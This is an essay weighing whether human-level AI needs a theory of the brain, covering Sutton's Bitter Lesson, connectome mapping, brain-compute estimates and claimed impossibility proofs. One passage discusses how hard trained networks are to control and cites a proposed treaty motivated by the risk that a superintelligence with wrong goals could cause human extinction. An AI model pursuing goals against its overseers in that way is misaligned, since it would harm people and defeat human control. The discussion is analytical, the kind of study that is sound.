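Today's language models use a method that compares far fewer things. In the usual design, the transformer, the network turns each word of a text into lists of numbers. It multiplies a list for one word with a list for an earlier word, item by item, and adds up the results to get a score. The higher the score, the more the network draws on the earlier word when it processes the later one. In a text of 100,000 words, this takes about five billion comparisons at each pass, which is feasible. The weights that produce the lists come from training, so no programmer decides what is relevant to what. Fodor could fairly reply that the text is only part of what a model has to draw on,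 and that its relevance scores may be bad. Still, transformers show that there are options besides the two he presented, looking too narrowly and searching forever.

The physicist David Deutsch has no doubt that machines can think. In his 2012 essay *Creative Blocks*, he derived this from the universality of computation, the principle that a general-purpose computer can simulate any physical process, including those in the brain. But he argued that the field had made no progress towards AGI in six decades, because it lacked a theory of how people create new explanations. He compared trying to build AGI without understanding how it works to expecting skyscrapers to fly if we make them tall enough.

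Deutsch gives the calendar as an example. For thousands of days he had seen only years that began with 19, yet he was not surprised in January 2000 to see one that began with 20. He had an explanation of how calendars work, and he could infer from it that the pattern would end. He concluded that thinking does not consist of extending patterns from past experience. The example counts against a system that only tallies the years it has seen. A system that had learned the rules of counting from other examples would also predict 2000, but Deutsch would then ask where its first explanation came from. That question is harder to answer for language models, because people supplied the explanations in the texts they learn from.

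### Learning what nobody can describe

Scientific American's *In the Year 9595* gives the popular form of the argument, that we don't know how the brain produces conscious thoughts, "much less how to program a machine to do the same". The weak point is the word "program". Someone writing a program by hand has to specify what the computer should do in each kind of case, which they can't do if nobody knows. So for hand-written programs, Allen and Greaves's premise is nearly a truism, and Dreyfus was right about expert systems.

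The builder of a learning system does not have to know how anyone arrives at a good answer. Training needs examples and a way to score the output, so the builder must be able to recognise a good answer or find people who can. Builders may not understand the system they have trained, either. An older essay in Nautilus says of trained networks that "the resulting structures are mysterious to us", and describes the work as largely trial and error with little theory behind it.

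According to a reader's comment on *Why the singularity is hard and won’t be happening on schedule*, Allen and Greaves's example of something AI could not do was to infer that a tightrope walker would have excellent balance. Current language models do this easily, although nobody wrote a rule about tightropes or first discovered how people draw such inferences. The problem looked so hard in 2011 that the commenter suspected human-level AI would not be far off by the time a machine could solve it.

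The best-known statement of the reply is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. Sutton saw the same pattern repeat over 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge of a problem into a system, which always helps at first and satisfies them. Later the gains level off, and the breakthrough comes from an opposing approach that relies on more computation, through search and learning.

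His explanation is that researchers plan as if they will always have the computers they have now. If computing power is fixed, building in human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a program. But if computing power per dollar doubles every two years, it grows 32-fold in a decade and about 1,000-fold in two decades, and methods that can use the extra power overtake those that can't.

His first case is chess, where the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Go followed the same pattern about 20 years later, with learning from self-play added to search. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, systems that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods based on hidden Markov models. These models treat speech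 as a chain of unseen states and calculate how likely each state is to produce the sounds in a recording. Neural networks later did much better while using even less knowledge of language.

Speech recognition is also a test of the complexity brake. In 2010 Skepticblog used it as the prime example of a technology with diminishing returns, because accuracy had improved more and more slowly. The slowdown was real, but it was caused by the methods of the time. Researchers overcame it by changing methods, without a matching advance in understanding how people hear speech. Brain science could still be subject to the brake even if AI research is not.

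Sutton chose cases in which learning won, so they cannot show that it always wins. The encyclopedia entry *Bitter lesson* reports that a study of 20 years of papers from a computer-vision conference found "strong adherence" to his principles. The study recorded the direction researchers took, which is weaker evidence than a comparison of results. Sutton's essay also does not say that understanding is useless. He holds that the contents of minds are too complex to write down, and that researchers should build in only the methods by which a system can discover them for itself. Researchers still have to find those methods, which Deutsch could say are the theory he was asking for.

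### What the builders of image recognition had to know

Sutton recalls that early computer vision researchers treated seeing as a search for edges or simple solid shapes, and later for SIFT features, which are hand-designed descriptions of small image patches that change little when the picture is rotated or enlarged. A programmer can find a vertical edge with three numbers, −1, 0 and +1. Given a row of six pixels with brightness 10, 10, 10, 200, 200 and 200, she multiplies the first three by these numbers, adds the results, then moves one pixel to the right and repeats. The outputs are 0, 190, 190 and 0, so the edge stands out. She chose the three numbers because she knew what an edge is. To recognise a dog this way, she would need to know which arrangements of edges make a dog, and nobody has managed to write that down.

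In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network in the ImageNet contest, which involved sorting photographs into 1,000 categories, including many breeds of dog. Their network slid small grids of numbers across each image, an operation called convolution. Training on 1.2 million labelled photographs set these numbers and the network's other weights, about 60 million in all. On new photographs, the network's five best guesses missed the right label 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

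To train the network, the three researchers needed a large collection of photographs that people had labelled correctly, fast graphics chips and a procedure for adjusting the weights. They did not have to know what distinguishes a husky from a malamute. They did not tell the network to look for edges either, although many of the grids in its first layer became edge detectors during training. The people who labelled the photographs contributed human knowledge, but only by giving the answers, and they never had to explain how they recognised a dog.

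The network's layout also built in the knowledge that an object looks the same wherever it appears in the picture. It did this through convolution, which applies the same grids of weights at every position. The first layer had 96 grids, each 11 pixels by 11 in three colours, for a total of 34,848 weights. Without sharing, each of the 3,025 positions would have needed its own set, or about 105 million weights in that layer. The idea came partly from brain science. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had found cells in the cat's visual cortex that respond to edges at particular angles, and Kunihiko Fukushima drew on their work when he designed a layered network for recognising patterns in 1980. In 2019 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued against Sutton that convolution is itself human knowledge that people built in.

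Later work removed most of that built-in knowledge as well. In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google cut images into small squares and fed them to a transformer as if they were words, without the usual convolutional layers. The system did somewhat worse than comparable convolutional networks when trained only on ImageNet's photographs. After training on about 300 million images it did as well or better, which suggests that more data had largely made up for the missing knowledge.

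So a little understanding of vision made learning more efficient, and a full theory was unnecessary. How far this generalizes depends on whether other abilities come with plentiful examples or a reliable score. Image recognition has both, and so does mathematics, where a computer can often check the answer. It is much less clear how to score a new scientific explanation when someone first thinks of it. Some theorists also claim to have proved that no feasible amount of data would be enough to learn human-like cognition as a whole.

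### Sutton's doubts about language models

Many people cite *The Bitter Lesson* in support of training ever larger language models, but Sutton himself is unconvinced. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview, the podcaster Patel asked him whether these models are an instance of the lesson. He answered that they use massive computation but are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge. He expects that they will run into the limits of the available text and that systems that learn from their own experience will supersede them, which would be another instance of the lesson.

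Sutton's main complaint is that predicting text gives a system no goal and no way to find out whether it was right. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that brings reward, so the system can check whether it acted correctly. Sutton says a language model learns what a person would say in a situation, not what will happen. Patel objected that models had already reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and so seemed to have the goal of solving problems. Sutton replied that mathematics is a special case because working out the consequences of assumptions is a kind of computation, whereas the consequences of physical actions have to be learned from the world.

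Patel also asked why developers could not start with a language model and add learning from experience. Sutton agreed that this is possible in principle, but said that in practice it "has always turned out to be bad", perhaps because researchers become attached to the human knowledge they began with. The history of Go only partly supports him. The version of AlphaGo that first overtook people, beating a top professional in 2016, had started by learning from human games. A successor that began with only the rules then beat that version 100 games to none, which showed that the human knowledge was unnecessary. Language models could likewise pass people at many tasks before something better replaces them.

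In a later interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton called language models both a positive and a negative example of his lesson, but he emphasized another defect more. When people use a language model, "the weights never change". The model can keep notes and use what is in the conversation, but its network learns nothing from the work. Sutton and Javed, his former student, have a commercial interest in this criticism because they have founded a company to build agents that keep learning, but the claim about the weights is correct for the usual products.

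They also reject the idea that developers can get past the limits of human text by generating artificial data. They argue that the world is far more complex than any simulation of it, and that someone has to decide which artificial data is good. The interviewer, Sonya Huang, said she understood that many newer self-driving car companies train mainly in simulation. Javed asked how many engineers it had taken to build the simulators and to correct them whenever they differed from real roads. He thus concedes that the method works for driving, but objects that it needs a team of experts for every new task.

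Sutton still disagrees with Allen and Greaves, because he thinks the remedy is a better learning method rather than a theory of human thought. But he does look to biology for guidance. He told Patel that if we understood a squirrel, we would be "almost all the way there" to understanding human intelligence, and that language is a thin layer on top. Patel disagreed, because no squirrel has gone to the moon or made a semiconductor.

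### What understanding may still be needed for

Demis Hassabis, the neuroscientist who runs Google DeepMind, also thinks that current systems lack important abilities, and in 2026 he named continual learning and memory among them. A single weight, *w*, is enough to show why continual learning is difficult. Suppose the loss on an old task is (*w* − 1)² and the loss on a new one is (*w* − 3)². Training on the old task brings *w* to 1. Training on the new task alone then moves it to 3, and the loss on the old task rises from 0 to 4. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Real networks have billions of weights, so there is usually some setting that suits both tasks, but ordinary training on the new task doesn't search for it.

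People can learn a new language without forgetting how to drive, so the brain must have some way to keep old skills while learning new ones. It seems to protect the connections that matter for old skills, and in 2017 a DeepMind team published a training method inspired by this, called elastic weight consolidation. The method estimates how important each weight was to the old task and penalizes changes to it in proportion to that importance and to the square of the change. It reduced forgetting on a series of tasks but did not produce a system that learns continually as a person does.

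Sutton's group has tried a method that draws less on the brain. Its algorithm, continual backpropagation, keeps resetting a small share of a network's least useful units to random values so that the network doesn't lose its ability to learn. Sutton says the ideas behind it make forgetting "totally curable", but this remains a prediction until someone demonstrates it in a large system in use. If he is right, neuroscience will have been helpful but not necessary. If such methods keep failing, there will be a stronger case for studying how brains keep learning without forgetting, though that case would apply to particular abilities rather than to cognition as a whole.

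Trained networks are also hard to control. Nobody can simply read a network's rules off its weights, so engineers cannot find and correct a faulty rule as they would in ordinary software. Many different rules can also fit the same training examples. The Dreyfus brothers used to tell a story, possibly apocryphal, about a network trained to distinguish photographs of forests with tanks from photographs of forests without them. It seemed to do well, but then somebody noticed that the tanks had all been photographed in one kind of weather, and that the network had learned to recognise the weather.

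Testing helps, but it can miss rare failures. A system that fails once in every 1,000 uses has about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 independent tests in a row. If people then use it a million times a day, it will fail about 1,000 times a day. This calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, which the photographs of tanks did not. To be confident about how the system will behave in untested situations, one would want to know what rule it is following.

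These failures may be tolerable in a system that can answer only narrow questions, but they would matter much more in a superintelligence. Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with the dangers of such machines, proposed a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The treaty would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research, partly because of the risk that a superintelligence with the wrong goals could cause human extinction. A full theory of the human brain might do little to reduce that risk, because a trained network may work quite differently from a brain. If Allen and Greaves had been right that the software requires deep understanding first, the danger would be smaller, because nobody could build a superintelligence without already knowing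 a good deal about how it thinks.

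## What brain science has and has not explained

Allen and Greaves's argument depends on the premise that science has barely begun to explain human cognition. Neuroscientists have mapped and recorded far more brain tissue since they wrote in 2011. We might understand the human brain poorly just because it is so large, so it makes sense to begin with a very small nervous system.

### A worm with 300 neurons

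The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is a millimetre long and has about 300 neurons, yet it tracks smells, sleeps, and learns to avoid things that have harmed it. In 1986 John White and colleagues published the first connectome of any animal, a map of the worm's neurons and the connections between them. The job took 15 years, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025). White's computer had 64 KB of memory and couldn't handle the work, so his team traced neurons through printed micrographs with coloured pens. They found about 5,000 chemical synapses, the junctions where one neuron releases a substance that acts on another.

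The worm's wiring diagram was mapped 40 years ago, but nobody has built a convincing digital worm, which suggests that a wiring diagram is not enough to explain a nervous system. The best-known attempt is OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011. Its first long-term goal was to reproduce the worm's behaviour in a variety of environments (Gleeson, Cantarelli and colleagues, 2015, *The OpenWorm Project*). According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the simulated worm can crawl, but it cannot yet follow chemical gradients or learn. Its neurons send signals to its body but receive none back. A newer model, BAAIWorm (2024), includes feedback from the body and surroundings and reproduces a realistic zigzag crawl. This is progress, but the model still reproduces only a small part of what a worm does.

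The main difficulty is that a wiring diagram doesn't show what each connection does. Two neurons that connect to each other look the same on the diagram whether the connections excite or inhibit. If both excite, activity in one neuron starts the other, and they keep each other active. If both inhibit, whichever neuron starts first silences the other, and the pair works as a switch.

Neurons also influence each other without being wired together. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues switched on single neurons in the worm's head with light and recorded how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often took different routes from those predicted from the connectome, because neurons release chemicals that reach cells they have no synapse with. Nobody has recorded much more than half of the worm's neurons at once. Electrical measurements exist for only a few of its ion channels,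 so OpenWorm's builders had to estimate many values from other species.

Lack of effort may partly explain the slow progress. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, for any species. They also think the tools for collecting the necessary data on the worm have only recently become good enough.

Even a simulation that moved perfectly might explain very little. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected the worm's connectome to a simulated fruit fly body. They linked the fly's 148 body sensors at random to the worm's 82 sensory neurons. Then they trained a separate neural network to turn the worm's motor neuron activity into forces on the fly's legs, rewarding it for imitating the recorded movements of real flies. The body walked realistically, although worms have no legs. The researchers call their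 model biologically meaningless because the added network did all the learning and a randomly wired network could have replaced the worm's connectome.

The result is a reason to be cautious about judging a brain model by its behaviour. It also counts against the strict version of Allen and Greaves's premise, because training produced a fly's walk without any account of how a fly's brain controls its legs.

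### From a fly to a cubic millimetre of mouse

*Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) presents the connectome of a whole fruit-fly brain, with 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses. Software traced the neurons through electron-microscope images, and scientists, trained proofreaders and volunteers corrected its mistakes.

The fly brain's wiring explains a fair amount about how it works. Philip Shiu and colleagues modeled the whole brain using the connectome and predictions of which neurons excite others and which inhibit them. They gave every neuron the same simple rule for when to fire, and the model still correctly predicted which neurons take part in feeding and grooming.

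Researchers understand the fly's sense of direction even better. In 2015 Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman recorded from neurons arranged in a ring and saw a single patch of activity move round it as the fly turned, like a compass needle. Theorists had proposed such a ring in the 1990s, in which neurons excite their neighbours and inhibit those further away. Only one patch of activity can last in a ring like this, and it stays in place until something moves it. Later experiments found the neurons that move it when the fly turns, and connectomes show wiring of the kind the theory requires. Neuroscientists therefore know what this circuit computes and how, but it tracks only the fly's heading, and nobody has a comparable account of how a person understands a sentence.

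Mammalian brains are harder to map. In 1979 Francis Crick gave "the exact wiring diagram for a cubic millimetre of brain tissue", along with the firing of all its neurons, as an example of an impossible request. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) describes a project called MICrONS that came close to meeting it. The researchers showed film clips to a mouse while recording about 75,000 of its neurons, then cut that part of its brain into nearly 28,000 slices, which five electron microscopes photographed over six months. The volume contains more than 200,000 cells, of which Zanichelli and colleagues count about 120,000 as neurons. Software detected 524 million synapses in it.

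The map is still a draft. By the 2025 release, people had checked only 1,433 axons, the long fibres that carry neurons' output. But the map already shows that neurons responding to similar things tend to connect to each other, across the layers of the cortex and across visual areas.

| Map | Neurons | Synapses | Human brain's neurons, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (1986) | about 300 | about 5,000 | 290 million |
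| Fruit-fly brain (2024) | 139,255 | 54.5 million | 620,000 |
| Piece of mouse cortex (2025) | about 120,000 | 524 million | 720,000 |
| Human brain (no map) | about 86 billion | about 100 trillion | 1 |

The piece of mouse cortex measured 1.3 by 0.87 by 0.82 millimetres, or about 0.93 cubic millimetres. A human brain, at about 1.3 million cubic millimetres, is 1.4 million times as large. At the speed of the MICrONS project, five microscopes would need about 700,000 years to photograph it. The images of the mouse tissue filled 2 petabytes, and images of a human brain with the same amount of data per cubic millimetre would fill 2.8 million petabytes.

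The cost of reconstructing a neuron is falling fast. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate it at $16,500 for the worm and about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. Even at $100 each, reconstructing a human brain's neurons would cost $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are harder to trace because they are larger and branch more. Lower costs also don't address the complexity brake, which concerns the difficulty of understanding the brain rather than mapping it.

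Recording a living brain is more limited than mapping a dead one. Microscopes can image preserved tissue over years, but a living brain has to be measured while it is active, and light and electrodes reach only part of it. The largest recordings in mice cover about a million neurons, or roughly 1% of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore expect that for large brains, researchers will have to infer what neurons do from their structure, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

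### Neuroscience tried out on a microchip

More data might not be enough to explain the brain. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a chip that engineers already understand completely, the MOS 6502. The Apple I computer used this chip, and the Atari game console used a close variant. Enthusiasts had photographed it under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect. Jonas and Kording simulated the chip as it started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and used the three games as stand-ins for an animal's behaviour.

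The researchers began with lesions, removing one transistor at a time to see which games would still start. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing any of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two games. Each transistor does a small job, such as helping to add two numbers, that has nothing to do with any particular game, so it would be a mistake to conclude that one of the 385 is specific to Donkey Kong.

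Other methods were also misleading. Some transistors switched on more often when the latest pixel on the screen had a certain brightness, as neurons in the visual cortex respond to certain images. But none of those the researchers examined had a direct role in setting the brightness.

They then used Granger causality, which tests whether adding one region's past activity improves predictions made from a second region's own past. It correctly detected that the registers, which hold numbers, affect the accumulator, where results collect. But it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers during Pitfall, and in Donkey Kong it falsely detected communication between two parts of the instruction decoder that work independently.

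The most successful analysis looked for a few patterns that could account for the activity of all the transistors at once. It identified two real parts of how the chip works: its clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. But no method came close to revealing what electrical engineering students learn, that the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, operates on the numbers in its registers and stores the result.

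There are good objections to drawing conclusions about brains from this experiment, and Jonas and Kording raise most of them. Unlike the chip, brains evolved, are noisy and work in parallel. Jonas and Kording observed the chip only as it started up three games, and their lesions would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation. Besides analysing data in bulk, neuroscientists often guess what a circuit does and design an experiment to test the guess, which is how they came to understand the fly's compass. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against the hope that enough data alone will explain the brain than against neuroscience as a whole.

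Some readers have drawn much more from it. Signorelli (2017), in *Can Computers overcome Humans?*, argued that if these methods reveal nothing useful about microprocessors, then either neurons do not work like computers or what we have learned about neurons from these methods is wrong. Neither conclusion follows, because the methods did reveal some useful things about the chip, and a method that explains little about one system may still yield true findings about another.

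The chip also shows that people can simulate what they do not understand, as Cannon said. Engineers know exactly how a transistor responds to its inputs, so the wiring map was enough for a perfect simulation, which would run just as well for someone who did not know what a register was. But Allen and Greaves were right that anyone copying a system must know how its parts behave, and scientists mostly lack that knowledge for neurons.

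### What neuroscientists say about memory and emulation

*What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists about how brains store long-term memories. Seven in ten agreed that memories consist mainly of lasting changes in which neurons connect and how strongly, rather than of molecular details. The respondents did not agree on which physical features must be measured to read a memory from a brain. Biologists have no code for memory like the genetic code, in which each group of three DNA letters specifies part of a protein.

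Survey respondents gave a median estimate of 41% for the chance that someone could, in theory, decode at least some memories from a perfectly preserved brain. Their answers clustered around 10% and 75%, with few near the median, so the field seems to have two camps.

The survey also covered whole-brain emulation, under a stricter definition than Chalmers's that requires the copy's behaviour to be indistinguishable from the original's. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of an emulated worm by about 2045, a mouse by 2065 and a human by 2125. For the human brain, the median date was 2075 for a 10% chance and 2200 for a 90% chance.

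Only 12% of the memory specialists contacted replied, as did 7% of a larger group from a computational neuroscience conference. One author has an interest in the subject because he or she works for a foundation concerned with biostasis, the preservation of bodies and brains, although the invitations did not mention preservation or emulation. Even so, the answers support Allen and Greaves's doubt that anyone would copy a human brain by 2045, since the typical respondent expects only a worm's brain to be copied by then. These dates are forecasts for copying brains, not for AI in general, which surveys of AI researchers address.

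### Predicting people without explaining them

Psychologists study cognition through behaviour, and a neural network now predicts that behaviour better than most of their theories do. In *Nature* in July 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues presented Centaur, a version of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 further trained on data from 160 psychology experiments. In these experiments, more than 60,000 people made over 10 million choices, for example between gambles.

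The researchers tested Centaur on participants whose data it had not seen. They measured its loss as in language-model training, but for the person's actual choice instead of the next word. Centaur's loss averaged 0.44, compared with 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for the particular tasks. This means that Centaur typically assigned a probability of 64% to the person's actual choice, while the psychologists' models assigned 57%. Centaur still predicted choices better than those models when the experimenters changed the story around a task, replacing spaceships with magic carpets.

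Llama without the extra training had learned mostly from ordinary text, yet it scored 0.58, almost as well as the models psychologists had built for the purpose. This is some evidence that psychology has explained only part of what is predictable in human choices.

Binz claimed in the title of his article that Centaur could "predict and capture human cognition", and critics objected to the word "capture". Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues found that Centaur could recall 256 digits in a memory test where people manage about seven. It would also give reaction times of a millisecond, too fast for any human nervous system. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the task instructions with an order to always give the same answer. A person would have obeyed, but on some tasks Centaur still predicted the original participants' choices better than the psychologists'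 models did. This suggests that it relied partly on statistical patterns in the answers and not on understanding the task.

These tests show that Centaur is a poor model of how people think, but it may still help researchers learn how they do. Binz's team looked for choices that Centaur predicted and a simple written-out strategy did not, and used them to revise the strategy. The revised strategy predicted choices in that experiment about as well as Centaur did, and people could read it. It is not yet known whether this method works for richer kinds of thought than choosing between two products.

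### How much computing a brain does

People arguing about timing also often cite a number from brain science, the brain's computing power. In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith asked how many FLOP (arithmetic operations) per second a computer would need to do tasks as well as a human brain.

His most direct method is to count the signals that arrive at synapses. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each receives a signal once every one to ten seconds, which makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. If imitating the effect of one signal takes 1 to 100 FLOP, imitating all of them takes 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.

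Another method starts from a part of the brain whose job engineers can already reproduce. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a computer would need about 10⁹ operations a second to do what the retina does, and scaled this up to about 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. A third method uses physics to set an upper limit. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so the brain, which runs on about 20 watts, can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If the brain erases at least one bit for every FLOP's worth of work, it can do at most that many FLOP per second.

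Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to match the human brain, given the right software, and that needing more than 10²¹ is unlikely. Simulating the brain's neurons would probably take more than 10¹⁵. Zanichelli and colleagues estimated that simulating a mouse neuron takes 300,000 to 4 million FLOP per second. If human neurons take the same amount, simulating all 86 billion would take about 3 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.

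A 32-year-old has lived for about 10⁹ seconds. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a brain would perform about 10²⁴ FLOP in that time. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing in AI, estimates that training took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, and about 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025. On these figures, GPT-4's training used about 20 times as much computation as a brain does in 32 years, and Grok 4's used about 500 times as much.

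If the central estimate is about right, a lack of computation no longer explains why machines do worse than people at some tasks. But the estimate is very uncertain. Over 32 years, a brain running at 10¹³ FLOP per second would perform 10²² FLOP, while one running at 10²¹ FLOP per second would perform 10³⁰, which is 2,000 times the computation used to train Grok 4.

The comparison also leaves out how each system starts. A baby's brain begins with a layout that evolved over hundreds of millions of years, while a language model begins with random weights. The two also learn from different amounts of material. Someone who read for 16 hours a day at 250 words a minute would read about 2.6 billion words in 30 years. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), several thousand times as many.

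Above all, Carlsmith's figure assumes the right software, which is what Allen and Greaves thought was missing.

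## Claimed mathematical proofs that machines cannot get there

Several writers claim to have proved mathematically that no machine can think as people do, or that nobody could build one that does in any realistic time. The proofs rely on different kinds of limits.

Some tasks are uncomputable, meaning no program can do them. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly predict, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. If such a predictor existed, somebody could write a program that ran the predictor on itself and then did the opposite of what was predicted.

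Other tasks are computable but intractable, because the time they need grows so fast that a computer could finish only small cases. In the problem called SAT, a logical formula contains *n* statements, each either true or false, and the task is to find out whether any combination makes the whole formula true. Trying every combination takes up to 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps. With 100 statements, a computer that checked a billion combinations a second could need 40 trillion years, whereas a method that took *n*² steps would finish in a hundred-thousandth of a second. Most experts believe that no fast method works for every formula, but nobody has proved it. Whether such a method exists is equivalent to the question of whether P equals NP. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*, and NP contains those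 where it can check a proposed solution in polynomial time.

A task can also be unlearnable even when a fast program for it exists. Anyone with the key to a good cipher can encrypt a message quickly, but someone who sees only messages and their encrypted versions cannot feasibly work out how to encrypt the next one. Learning can fail because there are too few examples to single out the right rule, or because finding that rule among the candidates takes too long.

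### Sorting the sceptics' arguments

*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) uses these distinctions to classify arguments that language models will never produce language as well as people do. It adds one category for arguments about limits on what a model can represent and another for the view that language is not a computational matter.

| Kind of limit | What the sceptic claims |
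|---|---|
| Computability | No program can produce human-level language |
| Computational complexity | A program could, but it would take too long |
| Learnability | A fast program could, but a language model cannot learn to do it from a feasible amount of data |
| Representation capacity | No setting of a language model's weights would do it |
| Category error | Producing human-level language is not a computational process |

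Fodor's argument about relevance belongs under complexity, but in a hedged form, because he did not claim that people always solve the problem exactly. The phrase "stochastic parrots", which Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues coined in 2021, belongs under representation capacity if it means that language models resemble n-gram models. An n-gram model counts which words tend to follow the last few words, so it cannot add two numbers of arbitrary length.

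Guerzhoy found that a surprising number of arguments are about learnability, including some that seem to claim more, such as LeCun's argument that language models lack a world model. Mathematicians have shown that a large enough neural network can approximate a very wide range of functions, so a network could probably represent a world model, but it is unclear whether training on text would produce one. The finding depends partly on how Guerzhoy sorts the arguments, because he classifies any claim that models lack some computable mechanism as a learnability claim by default. Still, the classification affects which evidence is relevant, since more data or better training might overcome a failure to learn but not an inability to represent.

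In 2020, Bender and Alexander Koller observed that the language model GPT-2 could not complete "Three plus five equals", and argued that no model trained purely on text would manage it. GPT-3, which OpenAI released the same year, could do such sums. If they meant that a model could not learn to do these sums from text alone, they were wrong.

### Gödel and the fallible mathematician

The best-known argument that thought is uncomputable relies on a theorem Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. The theorem applies to systems of axioms and rules that include ordinary arithmetic and whose proofs a computer can check. If such a system is consistent, meaning it never proves both a statement and its negation, it cannot prove its own consistency. Lucas and later Penrose argued that a human mathematician can see that the system is consistent, and so knows a truth the system cannot prove. They concluded that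 no computer can do everything the mathematician does.

The standard reply is that the theorem applies only to reasoners who never contradict themselves. An inconsistent system can prove anything, including its own consistency. If *A* is true, then "*A* or 0 = 1" is true, and if *A* is also false, then 0 = 1 must be true. Charlesworth (2019), in *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition*, points out that people are far from infallible and that experiments suggest they do not reason solely by formal rules. In experiments on estimating large numbers, a third of participants were off by about 30,000%. The theorem would therefore not apply to people, or to a program that made mistakes as they do.

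In a 1951 lecture, Gödel himself concluded more cautiously that either no program can accurately simulate the human mind, or there is a truth of arithmetic that the mind cannot master. Charlesworth rejects Gödel's argument because it also assumes that people are infallible, but he defends a theorem with a similar form. He concludes that either cognition is not computation, or people have a blind spot in comprehending it. Such a blind spot would support Allen and Greaves's doubts about whether we can understand our own minds, but it would not stop anyone from training a machine.

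### A brain too complex to model

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that the brain is too complex for anyone to model. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, a review by a computer scientist at Smith's university, sets out their reasoning, which in brief is:

1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. It is mathematically impossible to model a complex system well enough to predict its behaviour.
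3. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software, which requires such a model.
4. So human-level AI is impossible.

They define a complex system as one whose behaviour depends on more than the last step or two, and that cannot be described by averages without losing information. Fluid turbulence is one of the simplest examples.

Rapaport objects that step 2 is at most true of the mathematics we have now. Landgrebe and Smith compare their result with Turing's proof that no general method can determine whether any given program will stop, but they give no such proof. They support their claim that no future mathematics will help by citing the opinions of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg.

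The standard in step 3 is also too strict. Landgrebe and Smith note that even a good approximation of a complex system deviates from it exponentially over time. An emulated brain would therefore soon have different thoughts from the original, but it would still be thinking. That would satisfy Chalmers, who requires only approximately the same behaviour. Rapaport adds that people also act on partial models of the world, and that a self-driving car needs only to have fewer serious accidents than human drivers.

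Landgrebe and Smith argued that machines cannot learn to converse, because it is impossible even to begin collecting the data needed to train a network to respond appropriately to any given conversation as a whole. By July 2023, Rapaport had replied that ChatGPT arguably responds this way, though he distinguishes processing language from understanding it.

### The AI-by-Learning theorem

The most precise of these arguments comes from a group led by the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024), they claim to prove that creating human-like or human-level cognition by machine learning is intractable. They accept that cognition is a form of computation, so they agree that a machine with such cognition is possible in principle.

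They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution *D* of human behaviour. Each example pairs a situation *s* with something a person did in it. Her task, which they call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program *A*, no more than *K* bits long, that satisfies

Pr<sub>*s* ∼ *D*ₙ</sub>[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + *ε*(*n*).

The symbols mean the following:

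- *s* is a situation, written as a string of *n* zeros and ones, and *D*ₙ is the distribution for situations of that length. Pr is the probability when someone draws *s* from it at random.
- *A*(*s*) is what the program does in that situation.
- *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and |*B*| is how many there are.
- *B*ₛ is the set of behaviours that a person might show in situation *s*, and |*B*ₛ| is how many there are. The fraction |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| is therefore the probability that a random choice would look human.
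- *ε*(*n*) is the margin by which the program must beat chance.

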